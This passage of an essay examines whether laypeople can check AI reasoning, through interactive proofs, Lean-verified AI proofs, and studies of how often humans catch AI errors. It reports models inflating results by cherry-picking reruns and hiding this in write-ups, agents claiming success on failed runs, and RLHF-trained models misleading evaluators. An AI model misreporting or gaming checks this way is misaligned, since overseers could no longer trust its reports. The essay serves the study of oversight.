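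Tax advice has a different problem. Most returns are never audited, and without an audit the trustees see the same result whether the memorandum was right or wrong. Suppose the firm's 3,000 memoranda contain 150 serious errors, and the tax authority audits one return in a hundred. It will examine about 30 of the returns, and on average only one or two of the errors will be among them. The firm may hear about those years later, when it is already using a newer model. Audits are also better at revealing underpaid tax than overpaid tax, since the authority has more reason to look for underpayment.

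### Questioning an expert who may be bluffing

Asking questions can sometimes establish what a written document cannot. Peikert and Shantanam (2010), in *Zero Knowledge, Interactive Proofs*, lecture notes on cryptography, explain this with Coke and Pepsi. Suppose a taster claims that the two colas taste different, and a judge cannot taste any difference. Recipes would not settle it, because the judge cannot tell whether a recipe is genuine or whether two recipes produce the same drink. They can do this instead:

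1. The judge flips a coin where the taster cannot see it, and pours one cola or the other depending on the result.
2. The taster drinks and names the cola.
3. The judge compares the name with the coin, and rejects the claim if it is wrong.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip each time.

If the colas are identical, the taster can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576. If the colas do taste different and the taster has a good palate, the taster passes every time.

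Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the judge of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one. The same method works for the two networks. The judge secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks which network it came from. If the two networks are the same, the prover can only guess. Repeated correct answers are therefore good evidence for a "no" that has no known short certificate. Peikert and Shantanam also cite a 1992 result by Adi Shamir that a judge with limited time can question an all-powerful prover to check any claim a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would take far too long.

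Twenty right answers show that the taster can tell the colas apart, but not that the taster does it by taste, since one cola may be slightly darker, or that the taster's explanation of the difference is correct. The method depends on the judge knowing the right answer to each question while the taster does not, so it fails if the judge alternates the colas and the taster notices the pattern.

Questioning a chatbot usually lacks this feature. When trustees ask the AI whether it is sure that no exception applies, they don't know the answer themselves, and the AI can write a reassuring reply whether or not it is right. They could submit the same facts in a new session, with the names and order changed, and compare the two memoranda. If the advice changes, something is wrong. But the comparison won't reveal the error if the model overlooks the exception every time.

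### When the checker also makes mistakes

The judge in the cola test never misreads the coin. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions an AI model and sometimes gets the checking wrong. They use two error rates. One is *q*, the highest chance that a check passes a false claim even when the person performs it correctly. The other is the chance that the person performs it incorrectly, which is at most 1 − *c* if *c* is the lowest chance of a correct performance. A false claim fails whenever the person does the check properly and the check exposes the error, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). The claim therefore survives one round with a probability of at most

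1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

In the cola test *q* is 1/2. If the judge gets one check in ten wrong, *c* is 0.9 and the bound is 0.55 a round. Over 20 rounds, a false claim then has at most about a one in 156,000 chance of passing, which most judges would still accept. The judge's mistakes affect true claims more. If every mistake leads to a wrong rejection, an honest taster gets through all 20 rounds only 12% of the time. Stopping after six rounds raises this to 53%, but gives a false claim up to a 2.8% chance of passing. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

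The main example is an AI that proposes a schedule for a conference with ten sessions and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser writes a complete list of 100 requirements. Ten concern whether each session's speakers and room are available, and 90 concern whether any two sessions need the same room or the same speaker at once. In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If only one requirement fails, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting it. With *c* at 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would show for certain whether the schedule has any conflicts.

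Random checks do much better when each one is likely to expose any error. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices. The checker can multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the two original matrices in turn, multiply the same column by the AI's answer, and compare the results. If the AI's answer contains any error, the results differ at least half the time. In one example, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks let a wrong answer through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who redoes the whole multiplication and may make a mistake. They assumed the human error rates in these examples and have not tested the method on people.

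Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another. The questioner had no prescribed checks and could challenge whatever looked weakest. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of the right first answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

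The trustees could apply the schedule method to the memorandum by listing its 40 factual claims and checking each against the statute and the accounts. The missed exception won't be on that list, because the memorandum never mentions it. A tax lawyer could give them a different list, of perhaps 60 exceptions that often affect trusts, and they could make the AI show which fact rules out each one. Some of these would be easy to check, since the trustees know, for example, whether any beneficiary lives abroad. Others would depend on whether the law treats a payment as income or capital, and a layman might do little better than guess. Any exception the lawyer left off the list would remain unchecked.

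## Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, however long, and the person running the check doesn't need to understand any of the steps. This is the best counterexample to the premise that checking reasoning takes expertise in its subject (premise 3 of the pessimistic argument).

Nicolaas de Bruijn created an early proof assistant, Automath, in 1967, according to *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026). *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) explains that writing a formal proof by hand is slow and takes a lot of skill, because the proof cannot skip any details. AI models can now write formal proofs of very deep results almost on their own.

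### How a proof assistant works

Checking a theorem in Lean takes four steps:

1. Somebody writes a formal statement. It names the objects involved and the type of each (a whole number, say, or a function), lists the assumptions and gives the conclusion.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. Lean expands it into a proof term, which is a complete record of the rule or earlier theorem that each step uses and what the step applies it to.
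3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, goes through the proof term and works out what it proves.
4. The kernel compares the result with the formal statement. It accepts the proof if the two match, and rejects it if they differ or if any step breaks a rule.

Here is a very short theorem with its proof, in words:

- Statement: for any claims P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true.
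- Proof: take the second half of the assumption, then the first half, and join them in that order.

The kernel starts with the assumption, which counts as a proof of "P and Q". One rule lets it take the second half as a proof of Q, and another lets it take the first half as a proof of P. A third rule joins these into a proof of "Q and P". This result matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the proof term would prove "P and Q" instead, and the kernel would reject it.

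The check takes no mathematical insight. It is the same whether P and Q are claims about fluids or about family trusts. It also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. Longer proofs have more steps and cite harder theorems, but the kernel checks each step in the same mechanical way.

Users also have to look out for missing proofs and added axioms. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. An author can also add axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom can make anything provable. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.

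The checker is software too, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in how Lean ran compiled code, which allowed a bogus proof to pass. Lean's developers fixed it within days. Because of such flaws, careful users also run a proof through other, independently written kernels.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year finding a way around it.

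In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians already accepted Wiles's repaired proof, so this was an advance in checking rather than a discovery. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But he also told Anthropic that the same techniques would root out errors in published work.

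By late October, AI agents had rewritten in Lean the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors they found in the articles were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. Another 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most serious concerned a part of the proof known as the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A key claim in a 1986 proof of that theorem is false, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese news article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap, and the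 classification itself turned out to be right.

AI systems have also proved new results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem with a million-dollar prize asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, proved that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents worked together on the problem and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

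On December 2 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which here are rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space without stretching distances beyond some fixed factor. It asks whether every operator has an invariant subspace, a smaller space inside the large one that the operator never moves points out of. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes earlier mistakes by experts on this problem. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew their paper after a gap came to light within days. Per Enflo also claimed in 2023 that the answer was yes. His claim contradicts Claude's theorem, which has a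 formal proof.

AI systems also write bad proofs. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, writes that some of the more than 700 research papers OpenAI released on October 6 are wrong, and that they are "atrociously written". The four results above are reliable because they were checked, and an AI system's good record elsewhere would be a poor substitute for that check.

A smaller case is the clearest example of a person checking reasoning without expertise in the subject. Dmitriy Traytel helps develop AI tools for a proof assistant called Isabelle, but in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics, his cousin's field. To surprise his cousin, he asked Claude to formalise the main theorem of the cousin's latest paper, and mostly just encouraged it to keep going. Three weeks later he had a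 finished proof of more than 100,000 lines, and Isabelle had checked all of it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Traytel knew that the proof was correct, but that did not establish that it proved his cousin's theorem. The theorem's statement is complicated, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether the formal version means the same thing. Liehr and colleagues explain that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author thinks it means.

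Mistakes in the statement are more dangerous when they leave it true, because a failed proof attempt can reveal a false statement. One example from Liehr and colleagues is that the square root of *ab* is at most (*a* + *b*)/2 when neither number is negative. Without that assumption the claim is false, since *a* = *b* = −1 gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Nobody could prove the false version, and the failure would lead the author to recheck the statement.

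The invariant subspace problem provides an example. It asks about closed subspaces, meaning those that include every point their own points come arbitrarily close to. Suppose an AI system drops the word "closed" from the formal statement. It can then prove the opposite of Claude's result:

1. Pick any point *x* other than zero. Apply the operator *T* to it repeatedly, which gives the endless list *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on.
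2. Let *M* contain every point that one can make by scaling and adding finitely many points from the list.
3. Applying *T* to a point in *M* only shifts each ingredient one place along the list, so the result is still in *M*. *M* is therefore invariant.
4. *M* contains *x*, so it is more than the zero point. It is less than the whole space, because finite combinations from one such list can never fill a space of this type.

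Every operator therefore has an invariant subspace. The argument is sound and a kernel will accept it. But *M* need not be closed, so the argument settles nothing about the real problem, and anyone who announced a computer-verified "yes" would be giving the opposite of the correct answer.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) looked for this type of mistake. The auditors proved in Lean that the version without "closed" has the opposite answer. When they deleted the word from Claude's statement, Claude's proof failed, as it should. They also reran the original through three kernels and spelled out each definition in the statement, which confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles as ordinary space does. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the answer is no for the broader class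 of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would not have been new.

No program compared the Lean version with the paper. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges this in its own files and lists places where the two differ, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate.

Reading a statement is still far less work than reading a proof. Claude's theorem rests on 55,855 definitions and earlier results, but most of them belong to the proof, and the kernel checks those. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it names sixteen infinite families of groups of one type alone, along with 26 exceptional groups, and each needs a correct definition. Shared libraries reduce this work because people can check a definition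 once and then reuse it. In November Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry that other authors can build on (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*).

Mathematicians can also practise spotting mistranslations. Liehr and colleagues had an AI model translate a theorem into Lean twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and then tried to tell which was which. But they were mathematicians working on theorems from their own field. A layman could learn to read the symbols and still not notice that a translation had left out "closed".

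### Whether the statement fits the world

A statement can match its author's intent exactly and still be the wrong thing to prove. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. OpenAI's theorem therefore shows where the equations stop describing a fluid, not that water in a pipe will ever move infinitely fast. An engineer has to judge whether the result matters for an aircraft.

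*Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a plan for distributing public services among several districts. A computer-checked proof shows that no permitted plan costs less, but residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long.

Suppose the service is ambulances, each station costs $2 million a year, and the model requires only that the stations cover every district. One station can cover them all and zero stations cover none, so the cheapest plan is one station, which leaves the furthest district waiting 50 minutes. If planners also require that nobody waits more than 20 minutes, the cheapest plan might need two stations and cost $4 million a year. A proof assistant could confirm that each plan is the cheapest one that meets its requirements, but neither proof helps anyone decide whether cutting the longest wait by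 at least 30 minutes is worth another $2 million a year.

Yang proposes letting people revise the requirements. Residents explain what is wrong, experts turn the complaint into a new condition, AI works out what would have to be given up to meet it, and an institution with the authority to decide has to give its reasons. The AI and the proof assistant make each round faster, but somebody still has to notice that the model leaves out waiting times. In this example the residents notice because they are the ones waiting. Trustees who receive a formally verified tax calculation have no comparable experience to help them notice a missing condition.

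### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

In 1979, long before AI wrote proofs, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized the idea of formally verifying programs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it, and that nobody would do that with 20,000 lines of machine output ending in the word "verified". They also predicted that no large, real program would ever be formally verified. That was too pessimistic. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists compilers and operating systems among the software that people have verified with proof assistants. The false claim from 1986 also suggests that reading and discussion are less dependable than the three thought.

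Their other warning holds up better. A programmer whose program passes verification still doesn't know how it will behave in conditions the specification left out, and may have removed safeguards that would have limited the damage.

In a 1994 passage that Hullman quotes, the mathematician William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, measures success in mathematics by whether the work enables people to understand the subject and think about it more clearly. A correct proof that nobody can follow contributes little by that measure.

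Many mathematicians made the same point in 2026. According to Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, almost 5,000 of them, including 25 Fields medallists, had signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* by mid-September. The signers regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, similarly argues that solving problems was a good proxy while proofs were scarce but has become a bad one now that they are plentiful.

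Goedecke, a software engineer, questions whether AI systems really solve problems without producing useful ideas, and suggests that knowing a result is true may make it easier for people to work out why. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) suggests giving a good explanation the academic credit that a new proof used to earn. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) finds the tone of mathematicians' responses on blogs generally positive.

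Most of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, and a reader can agree with the signers and still accept that Claude's theorem is true. Tao's example of a certified cancer treatment that nobody understands is more relevant to verification, and the critics are surely right that a dying patient would take it.

But the certificate can't prove that the drug cures people, because nobody has a complete formal description of a human body. At most it proves something about a mathematical model of the disease. The decisive evidence is the phase 3 trial, which has the limits of any sample. If 1,500 patients take the drug and none of them dies of a side effect, then by the rule of three the death rate could still be as high as about one in 500. A dying patient would accept that risk, but a healthy person offered the drug to prevent cancer might not.

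Hullman replies to the critics that the thought experiment depends on the possibility that the AI exploited a weakness in the trial itself. Somebody would then have to find the weakness, and it is hard to know where to look when no one can explain why the treatment should work. Hullman makes the same point about research papers, because if the authors can't explain their own claims, there is nobody to consult when the claims fail. So people can confirm a proof without understanding it, but they may need to understand it to discover that they specified the wrong thing.

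### How much of law and medicine could go through a kernel

Tao observes that results outside mathematics can rarely be verified objectively, and that checking a proof requires no real-world data or experiments. Verified software comes closest to mathematics, because a compiler, for example, has an exact specification. Parts of tax law are similarly exact. If a trust pays 20% on its first $10,000 of income and 35% on the rest, somebody can write that rule formally and prove that an accounting firm's program follows it for every possible income, which no set of test cases could establish.

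Formal law could help with the missed exception. If somebody had written every exception as a formal condition, an AI system could supply a proof that this trust meets none of them, and the kernel could check it. The proof would still have to assume facts such as "this payment is income and not capital", which tax lawyers often argue about. The law also uses words like "reasonable", which courts interpret case by case. A programmer writing a formal rule must either leave such a word undefined, so that a person has to decide each time whether it applies, or choose a definition that a court may later reject.

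A kernel can check less in medicine. A proof can establish that the software in an infusion pump never delivers more than the dose a doctor entered. But whether that dose suits the patient depends on their kidneys, the other drugs they take and whether the diagnosis was right, which doctors have to find out by examining the patient.

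## What a human checker must know to find an error

Most legal and medical work has no formal version for a kernel to check, so somebody has to read it and look for mistakes. Suppose the trustees' tax memorandum overlooks a special rule for beneficiaries who live abroad. Finding and fixing the mistake takes four steps:

1. Suspecting where an error could lie. A tax lawyer wonders whether any beneficiary lives abroad, because the lawyer knows the rule exists.
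2. Producing evidence that would reveal it. Somebody asks the beneficiaries where they lived that year.
3. Recognising what the evidence means. One of them spent seven months working in Lisbon, and the lawyer knows whether the rule covers that.
4. Correcting the error. Somebody works out the tax again under the right rule.

The trustees need no legal training to ask where everyone lived, but they are unlikely to think of asking, and they may not see why seven months in Lisbon matters. Correcting the memorandum takes much of the skill of writing one, but a checker who knows that something is wrong can send it back for somebody else to correct.

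Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that a checker also has to work out what kind of statement they are reading. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature. A sentence like "the March payment is income" looks like a fact from the accounts, but it may be a legal inference that another lawyer would dispute.

### Where people stop looking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how far people get through steps like these. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's program had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions.

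One task was to add up a member's charges, some of which had been refunded or cancelled. The faulty program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose the error, because the program would report a balance of $50 instead of zero.

The researchers obtained 71 usable cases with a hidden defect and traced how far each participant got:

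| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checking a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Producing evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognising the defect | 30 |
| Fixing it | 26 |

Participants tested a relevant risk in 40 cases, and 26 of those ended with a fix. They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%. Most people checked something, but in 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its work. Trustees do the same when they ask a chatbot whether it is sure. In five cases the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't see what it meant.

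Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

Participants who rated their Python skills higher fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

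Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. They didn't check more often, but they recognised defects more often when they did. The effect of a warning may fade quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, people fixed 12 out of 24. When one correct program came in between, they fixed one out of 11, but that group had only six people.

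The 39% figure depends on the defects the researchers planted, so it is not a general rate at which people catch errors. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest task. Some said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check serious work more carefully.

### Doctors and lawyers

Ashoo divides checking a medical answer into three questions: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, whether the AI has interpreted them properly, and whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. A recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is genuine. Anyone can follow a citation, but it takes medical training to notice that a study excluded patients like the one being treated.

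Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether junior clinicians could detect hallucinations, or invented statements, in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They were no better at detecting errors that would have been more dangerous.

A randomised trial in *NEJM AI* tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician assessed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious planted errors. The errors were meant to be ones that trained doctors could identify, according to the trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath. The group with planted errors still scored 76%, against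 90% for the other group. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI. If the advice affected only those physicians, their scores differed by about 20 points between the two groups.

The physicians showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it does not flag. But the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without advice, so some of the gap may come from the benefit of correct advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, separated the two effects by giving some of their 111 novice medical students no explanation. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly improve them.

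Doctors also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* examined 1,000 alerts in which an AI system had flagged something in a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. A panel of experts rated 92% of the AI's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. A detection rate alone can therefore mislead, because a doctor who rejected everything an AI wrote would catch every error but also reject all the good advice.

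There is less experimental evidence about lawyers. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) had law students do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or with no AI. The students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but left some hallucinations in the work they handed in. Those who used Vincent AI left about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI.

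Practising lawyers have missed simpler errors. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public list of similar incidents, had collected several hundred by the end of 2025. A clerk with no legal training could have found these errors by looking up the citations. Charlotin's list doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers caught before filing.

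Scientists miss the same kind of error. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. Expertise doesn't help when experts don't check for errors, and one reason they don't is lack of time.

Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the time reviewers have. At three hours each, the accounting firm's 3,000 memoranda would take 9,000 hours to read. If the firm's only tax lawyer has 1,800 hours a year, that leaves 36 minutes for each. Research on patent examiners, which Naito also cites, shows that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents. Those patents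 are less likely to be valid.

### When an AI writes the research paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used checkers who had already spent months on the same question as the AI. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers about AI to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

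The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But the agent working on changed data had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Finding this flaw did not take an author's knowledge. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and one pointed out that six failed statistics could not establish the general claim. The AI reviewers also raised many of the human experts' other criticisms, but they listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. The human experts added the judgement that certain flaws were fatal. Similarly, a list of 40 possible problems with the tax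 memorandum is of little use to trustees who can't tell which one will change the tax.

These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Even ordinary expert review is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Open-ended research has no ground truth, or known right answer, to score reviewers against, so an author cannot always tell whether a rejection reflects good judgment or bad luck.

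*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the write-ups were misleading. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement but reported one.

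Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will beat the method's average by about 1.5 points, and a reader who sees only the best score will think the method works. In its working, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were.

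To catch a score inflated by reruns, a checker has to know that this can happen, ask how many reruns there were, and get the full record. Anyone trained in statistics could do this without being an expert on language models. But a checker needs to know the field's literature to recognise that a supposedly new method already exists.

A tool's message that it has finished is poor evidence that the work is complete. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on 849 failed runs by ten models in one coding tool. Of these, 641 still ended with a message that the work was complete.

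### Training can hide errors from the people who look for them

The idea that training on human ratings could teach models to mislead predates these studies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing two small models before and after training with rewards meant to imitate human judgement.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After one version of the training, the model was hardly more accurate, but the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. The share of the model's wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

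In the other task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. In a pilot, students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people typically wrote, and its code became harder to read. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

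Wen and colleagues took the correct answers about the passages from people who had read them without a time limit. The evaluators had only three minutes, and could have found the errors with more time.

People still miss errors in the 2026 studies, which involve much stronger models, but none of the studies compares the same model before and after training on ratings. *Looks Fine to Me* used deliberately planted defects. Epoch's transcripts show models inflating results in a way the models recognised as false, whereas Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' code and records and found no significant sign of hidden or misrepresented results. It is therefore still unclear how much training on ratings contributes to misleading work by current models.

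### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

People who can't judge an argument often judge the person who makes it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose two AI systems give the trustees opposite advice about the Lisbon beneficiary. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice could use:

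1. The arguments each expert gives, including the replies to the other's criticisms.
2. Whether other experts agree.
3. What people who assess experts think of them, including formal credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

One objection is that using this evidence also takes expertise. Trustees who know no tax law can't tell a good reply from an evasive one. If they can't recognise a good tax lawyer, they may not recognise a good licensing body either. And somebody has to know which past answers were right before there can be a track record.

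Goldman accepts part of this and reaches a mixed conclusion. A novice may be unable to follow either argument but still notice that one expert answers every criticism while the other ignores them. This is weak evidence when both advisers are language models, since a model can write a fluent reply to any criticism. Track records are more promising because some expert claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date. Tax advice can occasionally be checked in this way, when an audit or a court decides the question.

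Agreement between experts is weak evidence when one follows the other. Suppose the trustees think one memorandum is as likely to be right as wrong, and they ask for a second opinion. If an independent lawyer would agree with it 90% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, the lawyer's agreement raises their confidence from 50% to 82%. Another AI model that learned from the same texts might agree 95% of the time when the memorandum is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement would raise their confidence only to 54%. The trustees can understand this difference without knowing tax law, but they need some idea of how often the two models make the same mistakes.

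The objection is strongest if every novice has to assess every adviser alone. A tax lawyer could apply their expertise once, to score an AI system on 125 past memoranda, and thousands of trustees could then read the result.

### Whether judging takes the same skill as doing

Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that checking reasoning takes expertise in its subject. It doesn't follow that the checker must be able to do the work. Two experiments directly compare the skill of producing work with the skill of judging it.

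In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a grammar test and then had the top and bottom quarters grade other students' tests. The grades the top quarter gave had an average correlation of about 0.66 with the true scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.37 for the bottom quarter. People who were bad at grammar were worse at recognising good grammar, though they still did better than chance.

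In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues found that people can also judge arguments better than they produce them. Participants solved short reasoning problems and explained their answers. Each participant later saw one of his or her own arguments presented as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But these problems required only careful thought about facts on the page. Trustees who read the tax memorandum just as carefully still won't learn of a rule it doesn't mention.

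In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can understand a field in depth without practising it. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. In one test, he and a physicist each answered questions about the field, and nine specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't decide which was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

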